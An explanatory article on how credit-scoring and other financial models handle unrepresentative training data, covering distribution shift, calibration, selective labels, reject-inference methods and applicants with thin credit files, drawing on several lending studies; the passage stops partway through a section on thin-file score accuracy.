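# Unrepresentative training data and out-of-distribution inputs in financial AI

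## How lending models learn and what makes a case non-standard

Banks, card issuers and online lenders use statistical models to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Each model is a formula whose weights a computer has fitted to the records of earlier borrowers. Its training data are unrepresentative when they omit, or barely include, some of the cases the model will later score. An applicant from one of these gaps usually still gets a percentage that looks like anyone else's. Fraud alerts, automated house valuations and chatbots that answer money questions have the same weakness, but consumer credit has the longest history. Large American stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

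### From application to outcome

Suppose a nurse applies online for a $12,000 loan. The lender takes her income, job and requested amount from the application form, and gets her accounts, balances, late payments and the age of her oldest account from a credit-reporting agency. The model uses these inputs to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay, called the probability of default (PD). If her PD is 4 percent and the lender's cut-off is 8 percent, the lender approves her, perhaps within seconds. Evidence of whether that was a good decision comes only over the following months, as she pays or stops paying.

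Many lenders use a score instead of a percentage. In the traditional design that the Federal Reserve describes, each answer earns points, the points add up to a score, and a higher score means lower risk. A typical model uses only eight to fifteen characteristics. Some banks also have a person review applications that score within a set band around the cut-off, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, a US bank supervisor. The chapter's text dates from March 2007. Elsewhere, people are mostly no longer involved. Upstart, a US company that runs lending models for banks, stated in a May 2026 press release that more than 90 percent of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. This self-reported figure covers only loans, so it doesn't show how refusals are made.

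A lending model predicts whichever event its builders chose to record as "default", and the definition differs from bank to bank. For card customers with good credit, the FDIC lists a payment delay of 90 days or more among the usual signs of a "bad" account.

### What training minimises

The lender builds the model from past cases with known outcomes. It takes a sample of people's records as they stood on one date and looks up what happened over the next 18 to 24 months. The usual method is logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of no default) is a weighted sum of the inputs. The computer searches for the weights that minimize the average error over all the past cases.

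The error for a single case is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. If a borrower defaulted, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model had put the chance of default at 50 percent, and about 3 if it had put it at 5 percent. Confident mistakes are therefore penalized heavily, but only when the training data contain a case that exposes them.

The trouble for unusual applicants lies in the word "average". Divide the past cases into groups, and the quantity that training minimises becomes

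π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + π₃R₃ + …

where each π is a group's share of the cases and each R is the average error within that group. Imagine 100,000 past loans, of which 200 went to people with irregular income from abroad. Their share is 0.002. If a change in the weights doubles their average error from 0.3 to 0.6, the total rises by 0.0006. If the same change cuts everyone else's error by just 0.001, that takes about 0.001 off the total, which more than makes up for the rise, and the change stays in the model. A group with no past cases has a share of zero, so errors on it, however large, do not enter the sum at all.

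This is how the method is supposed to work, and correcting it involves a trade-off. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if a model minimises the weighted sum of group errors, any model with a different pattern of errors must do worse for at least one group. In a simulation with a 10 percent minority, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) found that ordinary training gave the lowest average error but the highest error for the minority. The alternatives that the paper tested did better on the minority but lost some average accuracy.

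Lenders often over-sample accounts with particular features, such as frequent late payments, so that the model predicts well for each segment and not just for the average borrower. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes more elaborate methods that give extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest error, or that balance every batch of training cases across groups. All of these methods need cases from the group, and repeating the same 200 loans ten times adds no new evidence. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) derives a lower bound on error for its setting that depends on the number of minority examples, whatever the algorithm.

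### Coverage and distribution shift

The training distribution is the joint pattern of inputs and outcomes from which a model's training data are drawn. Coverage is how well those data represent inputs similar to those of a new case. It varies by applicant, so one model can have excellent coverage of salaried homeowners in their forties and almost none of students. The FDIC applies the idea to whole markets when it warns banks that lend to riskier, "subprime" borrowers against relying on models developed solely for products aimed at safer borrowers.

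An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), a survey, notes that some studies treat "anomaly", "outlier", "novelty" and "out-of-distribution" as synonyms while others distinguish them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reserve "out-of-distribution" for inputs from a different distribution, and point out that an input from a sparse region of the training distribution does not necessarily mean the distribution has shifted. The broader definition is more practical for lenders because they cannot tell from a single strange application whether the population has changed or the applicant is a rare case from the same population, and the model has little evidence to go on either way.

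Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases the model is used on. It describes many cases taken together. X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, concisely sets out the standard division of distribution shift into types.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the chance of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when a lender starts advertising to students, its applicants become younger and have shorter records, but a student with a given record is no riskier than before. The model can still get worse because the population has moved into a region that the training data underrepresent, as Wang (2026) puts it in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*. *Managing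 dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example, but this case is less clear-cut. If prices rise too, a given salary no longer provides the same safety margin, so the relation between income and repayment also changes.

In label shift, the default rate, P(Y), changes, but the characteristics of defaulters and of repayers, P(X|Y), stay the same. If defaults become 50% more common in this way, Bayes' rule implies that every applicant's odds of default rise by the same factor. The old ranking of applicants therefore remains correct, but the old probabilities of default are all too low.

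Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that applicants with the same inputs now repay at a different rate. *Managing dataset shift* names sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy as causes. For instance, a lender that stops letting struggling borrowers skip a payment may get more defaults even though applications look the same as before, so inspecting the inputs could not reveal the shift.

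These types are idealised. Real portfolios mix them, and label shift also alters P(Y|X), in one particular way. In credit data from Experian's laboratory in Brazil, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) found covariate shift growing over time alongside a shift in P(Y|X). When a model's performance drops, Wang proposes that the bank test first for chance, then for a changed mix of products or sales channels, then for covariate shift, and attribute only the remaining drop to deterioration of the model itself. The procedure treats new products separately because they have no earlier counterpart for comparison. Wang tested it only on simulated data, but the order is sensible because it can spare the bank an expensive retraining when the drop came from a change in marketing.

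### Ranking and calibration

Whether a shift matters depends on what the lender needs from the model. AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over a stated group of cases. For example, about one in ten loans with a predicted probability of default (PD) of 10 percent should default. A lender that wants the safest thousand applicants needs only the ranking, but one that sets interest rates or approves everyone below a fixed PD needs accurate probabilities.

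Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, show that a model can keep its ability to rank borrowers by risk even when its predicted default probabilities are inaccurate. They trained three kinds of model on loans that LendingClub, a US online lender, made in 2013, and tested them on its loans from 2016. AUC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.61 and 0.66 and was slightly higher on the 2016 loans than on 2013 loans held back for testing. But the recorded default rate rose from 15.6 percent for the 2013 loans to 23.3 percent for the 2016 loans, and the models' probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points.

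The researchers then shifted every prediction by the same constant on the log-odds scale, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. The average miss fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, roughly as expected from label shift. Under pure label shift, the two default rates imply that odds should rise by a factor of about 1.6, so a predicted default probability of 10 percent should have been about 15 percent. With a cut-off between the two, that correction would turn many approvals into refusals.

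The public data omit loans that were still unresolved and include neither the length of the loans nor the date when outcomes were recorded. Some of the rise could therefore come from which 2016 loans made it into the file, so it is not enough to conclude that borrowers got riskier. Shoeibi and colleagues leave the cause open. They also needed the 2016 outcomes to choose their constant, which no lender would have when deciding whether to make a loan.

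AUC and overall calibration are both averages over a portfolio. The 2016 test set held 293,057 loans. If the predicted probabilities of default for fifty very unusual borrowers in that set had been wildly wrong, neither measure would have changed visibly.

### Three meanings of "unusual"

People who call an application unusual may mean that it is unusual for the applicant, rare in the data, or likely to be misjudged by the model. Often, only one or two of these are true.

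A case can be unusual for a customer but common in a model's training data, or the reverse. A $3,000 sofa is an unusual purchase for a customer who has never spent more than $200 at once, and card issuers score such changes from the customer's own payment and usage history. But thousands of other customers have bought sofas, so a model trained on all of them has plenty of evidence about what such a purchase means. A man who has been paid in a foreign currency for twenty years is doing nothing unusual for him when he applies for a loan, but the lender may never have had an applicant like him.

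Rarity is a poor predictor of error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examines image classifiers, where the two are easy to tell apart. One classifier was right on about 94 percent of the original test pictures and still right on about 80 percent after they were brightened. An alarm that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar would throw away many of those correct answers and miss the errors on about 6 percent of the original pictures.

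A lending model misjudges an applicant when its estimated probability of default (PD) is far from the rate at which people in that position actually default. Unlike the label on a picture, a PD of 4 percent can't be judged right or wrong from one borrower's outcome. A retired surgeon with forty years of clean credit who wants to borrow $500 may be nearly unique in the data, but almost any reasonable model will assess her correctly. A model can fail on more ordinary applicants, such as two hundred people with average incomes and credit records who all work at a factory that is about to close. Each resembles thousands of past borrowers, so the model gives them a PD of 4 percent. The true figure may be 20 percent, but the inputs contain no sign of the higher risk.

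Poor coverage in the training data is a reason to doubt a model's estimated probability of default (PD), but it does not show that the PD is wrong, let alone that the applicant is a bad risk. Two hypothetical applicants illustrate how poor coverage can arise. Applicant A has an income far above any in the training data but is otherwise ordinary. Applicant B has a high income and a very short credit history, like a senior engineer who has just moved to the country. The training data contain many high earners and many people with short histories, but almost nobody with both characteristics. Comparing each input with its range in the training data would flag A but miss B, because each of B's inputs is within its usual range.

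### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps in the data come from the lender's own past decisions. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, a problem known as selective labels. If its staff used to turn away people like B, the data don't show whether those refusals were right. The lender could find out by approving a sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but the FDIC considers it too costly to make such loans just to improve a model.

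Thin records, such as B's, are another source of non-standard cases. A credit file with one account, opened four months ago, provides few of the inputs the model relies on, and very different people can have files that look the same.

The last source of non-standard cases is change that occurs after the training data is collected. The Federal Reserve reports that lenders typically re-estimate their models every couple of years. Outcomes take another 18 to 24 months to observe, so by the end of its use a model may be scoring applicants based on borrowers' records from about four years earlier.

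## Training data that contain only approved applicants

A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications in a year and approves 3,000. Two years later it has 3,000 records with an outcome and 7,000 without one. It fits its next model to the 3,000 and uses it to score everyone who applies, including people similar to the 7,000 it rejected. If it rejects most of those people too, the training data for the following model will have the same gap, and the lender's records won't show whether the rejections were mistakes.

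Training data that contain only approved applicants are an example of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in 2017, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). Their method uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a strict loan officer and a lenient one see similar applicants, the lenient officer's extra approvals provide some evidence about the people the strict one refused. A lender that runs every application through a single model can't make this comparison.

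Fraud screening has the same gap, because nobody learns whether a blocked payment was honest. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning in E-Commerce Payment Fraud* (2026) describes a system that uses newer models' scores in place of the missing outcomes, but cautions against treating the results as true labels.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

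How much damage the gap does depends on why the outcomes are missing. Let X be the recorded inputs, Y the outcome and A the lender's decision to approve. Outcomes are missing at random if

P(A | X, Y) = P(A | X)

Outcomes are missing at random if, among applicants with the same recorded inputs, future defaulters are as likely to get a loan as future repayers. The name is a little misleading, since approval can depend to any degree on those inputs. Outcomes are missing not at random if the two groups' chances of approval differ, which happens when approval depends on something that the inputs leave out and that is also related to repayment.

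Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications with identical recorded inputs, and 100 of the applicants would default. If the lender tightens its cut-off halfway through the year, approving the first 500 and refusing the rest, about 50 of the approved borrowers default and the model correctly learns a rate of 10 percent. Now suppose the scorecard passes all 1,000, but an employee checks court records and refuses 200 people with debt judgments against them, 60 of whom would have defaulted. The other 800 include 40 defaulters, so the model learns a rate of 5 percent. That rate is correct as long as the employee keeps checking. If the lender later automates the process and drops the check, the model will assign a PD of 5 percent to everyone in a group that defaults at 10 percent, including the people with judgments, who default at 30 percent.

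*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions overrides for court judgments as one cause of outcomes missing not at random. Another is a lender losing access to an input that its old scorecard used, for example because of new privacy rules. A lender usually can't tell from its data whether outcomes are missing not at random, because it didn't record the factor that would show this.

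If outcomes are missing at random, approved applicants with given inputs are typical of all applicants with those inputs. In principle, a method like logistic regression then needs no correction, provided its formula has the right shape. But if the lender has approved nobody with certain inputs, the model has to extrapolate from people with different inputs, and the equation above does not show how accurate that extrapolation will be.

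### What one lender's random sample revealed

Kozodoi and colleagues could check the extrapolation because they had data on loans approved at random, which lenders almost never collect. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, had randomly approved 1,967 applications, including some from people it would normally refuse. The data also covered 39,579 other accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones, with 2,409 inputs for each application. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the loans accepted in the usual way, 39 percent were bad, compared with 66 percent of those approved at random.

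A scorecard that works should approve people with a lower bad rate, so the difference isn't a fault in itself. It also allows a rough estimate of the bad rate among the people Monedo refused. Monedo historically accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applicants. If the people in the random sample whom it would normally have accepted also had a bad rate of 39 percent, the rate among the others must have been between 73 and 84 percent. So between about one in six and one in four of the people it normally refused would have repaid.

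The usual way to judge a model is to hold back some accepted loans and see how well the model predicts them. Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random sample to check this method, comparing its results with the model's actual performance on the sample. The method's estimates of AUC had a typical error of 0.123, about a quarter of the distance between guessing and a perfect ranking. This figure is a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

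Evaluating models only on accepted loans can also lead the lender to pick the wrong one. In an earlier study with a similar unbiased sample, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained models with many different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted loans and once on the unbiased sample. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.013), so choosing among those models by their AUC on accepted loans would have been little better than choosing at random.

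The 2024 paper proposes a remedy called Bayesian evaluation, which includes the rejected applicants in the test. The method takes each rejected applicant's probability of default from an older scorecard and draws a random outcome with that probability. It then calculates the AUC over accepted and rejected applicants together, repeats the process many times and averages the results. This reduced the error in AUC from 0.123 to 0.011.

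Bayesian evaluation works best when the test data come from one period and contain accepted and rejected applicants in their true proportions. In simulations, it did better than testing on accepted loans even when the older scorecard's probabilities were badly wrong. But the outcomes it draws for rejected applicants are based on those probabilities, so they add no new information about how those applicants would have repaid. If the scorecard was wrong about a few hundred newly arrived engineers, the draws will repeat its mistake, and a new model that makes the same mistake will score better for it. The method is therefore good for correcting the overall figure for a portfolio, but it is a poor way to discover that the model misjudges a small group.

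### Harm to testing and harm to training

Training a model only on approved applicants makes it worse, and testing it only on approved applicants makes it look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues separated these effects with a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. Over 500 rounds, they used a model to approve some of the simulated applicants, retrained it on the ones it had approved and then applied it to a new batch. When tested on its approved loans, the model appeared to select borrowers with a bad rate of about 1.4 percent, but the bad rate was about 21 percent when it selected from new applicants.

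Much of that difference arises because the test is too easy. Picking the safest third of applicants who have already passed a screening is much easier than picking the safest third of all applicants.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the outcomes of all applicants, including outcomes a real lender would never see. Training only on approved applicants produced a bad rate about 6 percentage points higher than this model's, and testing only on them made the lender underestimate its bad rate by about 20 points. A lender that expects a bad rate of 1.4 percent will also lend too much and charge too little.

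A 20-point gap isn't typical, though. On the Monedo data, the same kind of estimate was off by 3.6 points, and Bayesian evaluation reduced this to 1.3. Improving testing still seems a better use of money than improving training. Using assumed loan sizes and interest rates, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their improved training method could add up to 2.1 cents of return per dollar lent, and that using Bayesian evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept could add up to 5.7 cents.

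### Methods that fill in the missing outcomes

Reject inference methods estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Specialists still disagree about whether they work. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract from Edinburgh, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider reject inference good practice with moderate gains. The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. It performed worst on the Monedo data, which makes sense if up to a quarter of those applicants would have repaid.

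**Reweighting** makes some approved loans count more than others in training. The weight for inputs x is

w(x) = (share of all applicants with inputs x) / (share of approved applicants with inputs x)

Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants from groups that are underrepresented among approvals. If students make up 10 percent of applicants but 2 percent of approved ones, each approved student counts five times. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that approved and rejected students would repay at the same rate. If the approved students got their loans because an employee knew something good about them that isn't in the data, reweighting gives five times the weight to students who don't represent the rest.

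Reweighting approved loans to represent all applicants also becomes unreliable when approvals are rare. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines a German bank that accepted 63.4 percent of applications from existing customers but only 6.5 percent of those from new ones. The formula it analyses gives each approved loan a weight of one divided by its estimated chance of approval. The largest weight was 307, so one borrower's outcome represented those of 307 applicants. Because the weights were so uneven, the bank's 4,000 approved loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Excluding new customers would have made the weights much more even, but they are the applicants the bank most needs to learn about.

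If a lender has approved nobody in a group, the formula divides by zero and there is no loan to weight. This can affect a large share of applicants. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, found 390,644 applications in LendingClub's records for 2012, of which 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, the company's minimum. None of those low-scoring applications led to a loan, so reweighting the loans that LendingClub did make cannot add any cases from that group.

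**The Heckman model**, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, is meant to account for information the lender had but didn't record. It uses one equation for approval and another for default, and estimates the correlation between their unexplained parts. If staff approve some applicants with weak records, and those loans turn out better than the records would predict, the model treats the difference as the result of something the staff saw. It then estimates that the applicants they refused were riskier than their records suggest. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) describes a similar motivation for such corrections: a variable missing from the model links getting a loan to later repayment.

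The Heckman model's inference relies on the unexplained parts of approval and repayment following a normal distribution. It also goes wrong when approval and repayment are very closely related, as they are under a good scorecard. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the model made extremely poor predictions when approvals followed the scorecard, and it beat their own method only when staff overrode more than a fifth of decisions. The model might suit a bank that still relies heavily on loan officers, but most lenders are relying on them less.

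In **self-labelling**, a lender trains a model on approved loans and uses it to score rejected applicants. The lender adds the applicants with the most confident predictions to the training data, recording each prediction as though it were the real outcome, then retrains the model and repeats the process. However, a confident prediction isn't evidence of whether the applicant would have repaid. If the first model wrongly gives a rejected applicant a 2 percent probability of default, the next one trains on her as a good borrower and becomes more confident about anyone who resembles her.

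Kozodoi and colleagues try to limit these errors by labelling far fewer people. They first filter out the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because predictions about them are least reliable, and those who are most like the accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels only those with the highest and lowest predicted risk, assigning more bad labels than good ones. They then train a more powerful model on the resulting data.

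The table shows how the methods performed on Monedo's random sample. The last column is the bad rate among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

| Method | AUC | Bad rate among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count all rejected applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model, probit version | 0.744 | 30.2% |
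| Heckman model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-labelling with a filter | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method results in about 18 fewer bad loans per thousand approvals than ignoring the rejected applicants, which is a useful but modest gain. Three of the five researchers worked at the lender whose data they used. In their simulations, where only 30 percent of applicants were good borrowers, the improvement appeared only when the lender accepted fewer than 20 percent of applicants.

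The filter contributed more to the improvement than any other step. This is discouraging for unusual applicants, because the filter works partly by excluding the most unusual ones. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, similarly label the rejected applicants who most resemble accepted ones, to avoid blind extrapolation. The more careful versions of reject inference thus extend a model's knowledge slightly beyond the people it already covers, and they do so by leaving out applicants who differ more.

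### Why the German bank's data can't identify the correction

If outcomes are missing not at random, a lender needs additional information to estimate how approval depended on repayment. One possible source is a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but is unrelated to the approval decision after accounting for repayment and the other inputs.

Suppose that long-term residents repay more often than recent movers with otherwise identical records, and that the bank never looks at how long applicants have lived at their address. If its staff have some unrecorded way of spotting good payers, they will still approve long-term residents more often, because more of those residents are good payers. The size of that difference can be used to measure how well the staff spot good payers. But if time at an address has almost nothing to do with repayment, approval rates will barely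 differ however skilled the staff are, so the difference can't be used to measure their skill.

In 2013 Bücker and two colleagues applied this idea to the German bank, which had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. They used months at current address as the shadow variable, which looked reasonable because it had the least significant effect on approval of all the characteristics. In the 2026 paper Bücker reproduces the old results and checks the other requirement, that the variable predict repayment. It hardly does, since its chi-squared statistic, a measure of how much it adds to the prediction, is 0.33, against a conventional standard of 10.

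This makes the correction very imprecise. The best estimate implies that the odds of approval were 939 times as high for a good borrower as for a bad one with the same recorded inputs, but the nominal 95 percent range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times. The bank's staff may have had barely any insight beyond the recorded inputs, or they may have been close to infallible. Bücker adds that he hasn't established whether the range really has 95 percent coverage.

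He looked for a better shadow variable among all 13 characteristics on the bank's scorecard and found none. Four showed no clear effect on approval, but their statistics for predicting repayment were at most 3.0, below the standard of 10. Only the credit bureau score passed that standard, and it was one of the three characteristics that mattered most for approval. He repeated the search on 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014, where all six available characteristics affected approval.

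Bücker gives a short proof that characteristics that predict repayment can't be shadow variables. The proof assumes that a characteristic influences approval only through the score, and that the lender has built the score to predict default as well as possible. Any characteristic that helps to predict default will then change the score, and therefore the chance of approval.

A researcher could exploit gaps in the proof. For example, if the youngest and oldest applicants default most often, a scorecard that can only add or subtract points in proportion to age can't use that pattern, so the pattern might serve as a shadow variable. But finding a shadow variable requires knowing something about which refused applicants would default, which is what the researcher set out to learn.

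The alternative is to assume a limit on how much staff could tell about applicants beyond their records, and see which conclusions still hold. For existing customers, Bücker assumes that a good applicant was at most 1.65 times as likely to get a loan as a bad one with the same records. Nine weights in the bank's model had looked statistically significant when he considered accepted loans alone. Under this assumption, only the weight for the lowest credit bureau class still had a clearly determined sign. A bank could safely conclude little more from these data than that people in that class are riskier.

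### Retraining on a model's own guesses

When a lender retrains its model, errors in the filled-in outcomes can carry over into the next version. Bücker cites *The illusion of improvement* (2026) by Bruno Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, which finds that reject inference can raise accuracy over a cycle of retraining while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases of interest that a model identifies. If 5 of every 100 borrowers default, a model that never predicts a default is 95 percent accurate but has a recall of zero for defaulters.

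Retraining without reject inference seems to be less dangerous, though the evidence is mixed. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found in an earlier paper, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, that accuracy deteriorates slightly when models train on data with survival bias, meaning data from which earlier screening has removed some cases. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model retrained only on the real outcomes of its approved loans slowly improved as loans accumulated, but it never performed as well as the model trained on everyone's outcomes. The simulated population stayed the same throughout, unlike real populations.

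### What a lender can know about its worst errors

All the figures so far are averages over a portfolio. Mansouri asks what a lender with selective labels can establish about its model's largest errors. He measures them with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst predictions, such as the worst 5 percent. The loss for one prediction is usually the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

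In an extreme example, a lender knows the outcomes of 25 percent of a population in which everyone has the same inputs, and half of those known cases defaulted. One model predicts that nobody defaults and another that everybody does. Each is wrong on half of the known cases, so they look equally good. If all the hidden cases would have repaid, the average loss over the worst half of the predictions is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. The known cases look the same in both scenarios, so the lender cannot use them to tell which model is better, however many it collects.

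The lender can draw useful conclusions only by assuming a limit on how much the hidden cases differ from the known ones. Mansouri expresses this limit as a number, Γ. For applicants with the same inputs, the odds of default among hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among known cases. If Γ is 2 and the known default rate is 50 percent, the hidden rate is between one-third and two-thirds. He uses this assumption to derive the exact range of worst-case losses that fit the data. In one simulation, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the reported range from 0.61 to 0.15, but the width would still be 0.095 with infinitely many cases.

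The choice of model can depend on the applicants missing from the data. Mansouri compared three models on the 2012 LendingClub data by their loss on the worst 5 percent of predictions. On issued loans, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest loss, 0.661. When he estimated the loss for all applicants, that model had the highest, 0.813, compared with 0.805 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for a tree-based model. This estimate assumes that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same inputs, and it extrapolates to the 180,903 people with scores below 660. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the ranking is sensitive to which applicants are included, but only weak evidence that the tree-based model is best.

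As a stronger test, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes and concealed more than half of them, with Γ set to 3. Assuming no hidden difference, his procedure ranked all 120 pairs of models, 60 at each of two tail levels, and got 16 wrong. When it allowed for the true Γ, it ranked 37 of the 60 pairs correctly at the stricter level and left the other 23 undecided. A lender using it would know which comparisons its data can't settle.

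He then uncovered some of the concealed outcomes, choosing them by how much uncertainty each would remove. Uncovering about 16 percent of the outcomes eliminated a median of 61 percent of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16 percent of the uncertainty when he chose outcomes at random.

### Approving some applicants at random

Mansouri could uncover the outcomes in that experiment because they existed, but a loan that nobody made has no outcome. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. However, the other loan probably had a different size and price, and there is still no record for people whom every lender refuses. A lender can find out directly by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject.

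If the lottery gives each applicant a known chance of approval, the outcomes are missing at random by design, and the lender doesn't need to guess what its staff knew. Monedo's sample of 1,967 was large enough to estimate the overall bad rate to within about 2 percentage points and to show the error in testing on accepted loans.

Random approvals are much less informative about rare kinds of applicant. A group that makes up 0.2 percent of applications would contribute about four people to a random sample of 2,000, and collecting a hundred of them would take 50,000 random approvals. A lender that cares about unusual applicants should therefore give them a higher chance of random approval and record each applicant's chance, so that it can still calculate correct overall figures. Mansouri's result on choosing which outcomes to uncover suggests that such targeting can be much more efficient,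 though he tested it only on simulated populations and on loans that LendingClub had already made.

The FDIC's view that such loans are too expensive is understandable but a bit sweeping. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 with interest of about 17 percent in their profit estimates. If the lender loses half of what it is owed on each bad loan, a sample with Monedo's bad rate loses roughly $80 per loan, or about $160,000 in total. If better testing then improved returns by one cent per dollar lent, the lender would recover that loss after some 42,000 ordinary loans, which is close to the number of accepted applications in Monedo's file. This seems affordable for a large lender making small loans, but obviously not for mortgages.

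The harm to borrowers is harder to justify. About 1,300 people in Monedo's random sample fell at least three months behind on their loans. Under the earlier assumptions about whom Monedo would normally have accepted, between 1,000 and 1,150 of them had loans that it would otherwise have refused. By the same calculation, between 190 and 430 people repaid loans that they would not otherwise have got. Those who repaid benefited, but at least twice as many people were left with arrears and possibly a damaged credit record.

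Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but the results would be less relevant, since someone who can repay $100 may not be able to repay $1,000. The lender can also restrict the lottery to applicants just below the cut-off, where the expected harm is lowest, but then it learns nothing about applicants further below.

It makes more sense to choose applicants for random approval by how much evidence supports each refusal. If thousands of past loans show that people with a certain record usually default, the lender learns little from approving another one at random, and the loan will probably leave the borrower worse off. When a refusal rests on a handful of cases, as it does for many recent immigrants and others with little credit history, the lender doesn't know whether the loan would hurt the applicant, and it learns a lot from each outcome. A lottery limited to such people, with small loans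 and lenient treatment of arrears, would be easier to defend than Monedo's.

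## Applicants with little recorded history

By making small loans to randomly chosen applicants with short credit records, a lender could learn how often such applicants repay, but not which of them will, because their records contain too little information to tell them apart.

Imagine 1,000 applicants who each have one credit card, opened four months ago, and no late payments. Half have a 2 percent chance of default and half have an 18 percent chance, but the difference comes from savings and job security, which a credit file doesn't record. A lender that has seen only 20 such people might put their default rate anywhere between 5 and 20 percent. After seeing 20,000, it will know the rate is 10 percent, give or take half a point. It will then assign all 1,000 applicants a 10 percent probability of default, which is wrong for every one of them. If its cut-off is 8 percent, it will refuse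 the 500 safer applicants along with the rest.

If a lender's training data includes only 20 past applicants with little recorded history, collecting more cases solves the shortage. Even with 20,000, the lender would still know too little about each applicant, and only another input, such as savings, would help. Statisticians call the uncertainty that more cases would remove epistemic, and the rest aleatoric.

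It's easy to confuse these problems because the same people often have both, as Applicant B, the newly arrived engineer, does.

### People without a usable score

Score providers return no score for the thinnest files. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in June 2025, gives the official US figures for December 2020. At that time, 2.7 percent of adults, or 7.0 million people, had no credit record. Another 9.8 percent had a record but no score, a group that *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), from the lenders' trade body AFSA, puts at 25.4 million people. Together, the two groups made up one adult in eight.

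The CFPB estimated in 2015 that 11.0 percent of adults had no credit record in 2010, but it has since corrected that figure to 5.8 percent. Its original data left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people it had wrongly counted as having no record had one that the scoring model could not use.

A credit record can lack a score because it is stale, meaning that no lender has reported recent activity (5.9 percent of adults), or because it has too few accounts with enough payment history (3.9 percent). A retired couple who paid off their mortgage years ago and now use only a debit card could fall into the stale group despite decades of reliable payments. Each scoring model has its own proprietary minimum requirements for a record, so a person may have a score from one provider and none from another. The CFPB's count relies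 on a single commercial model, which the agency believes is relatively strict about which records it scores.

When an applicant has no credit score, the lender at least knows that it has little information about her. An applicant whose file barely meets the minimum for scoring is in a more awkward position, because her three-digit score looks as well founded as anyone else's.

### How much less the scores predict

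Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less accurate such scores are. They obtained the credit records of 50 million US consumers from the credit bureau TransUnion and tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

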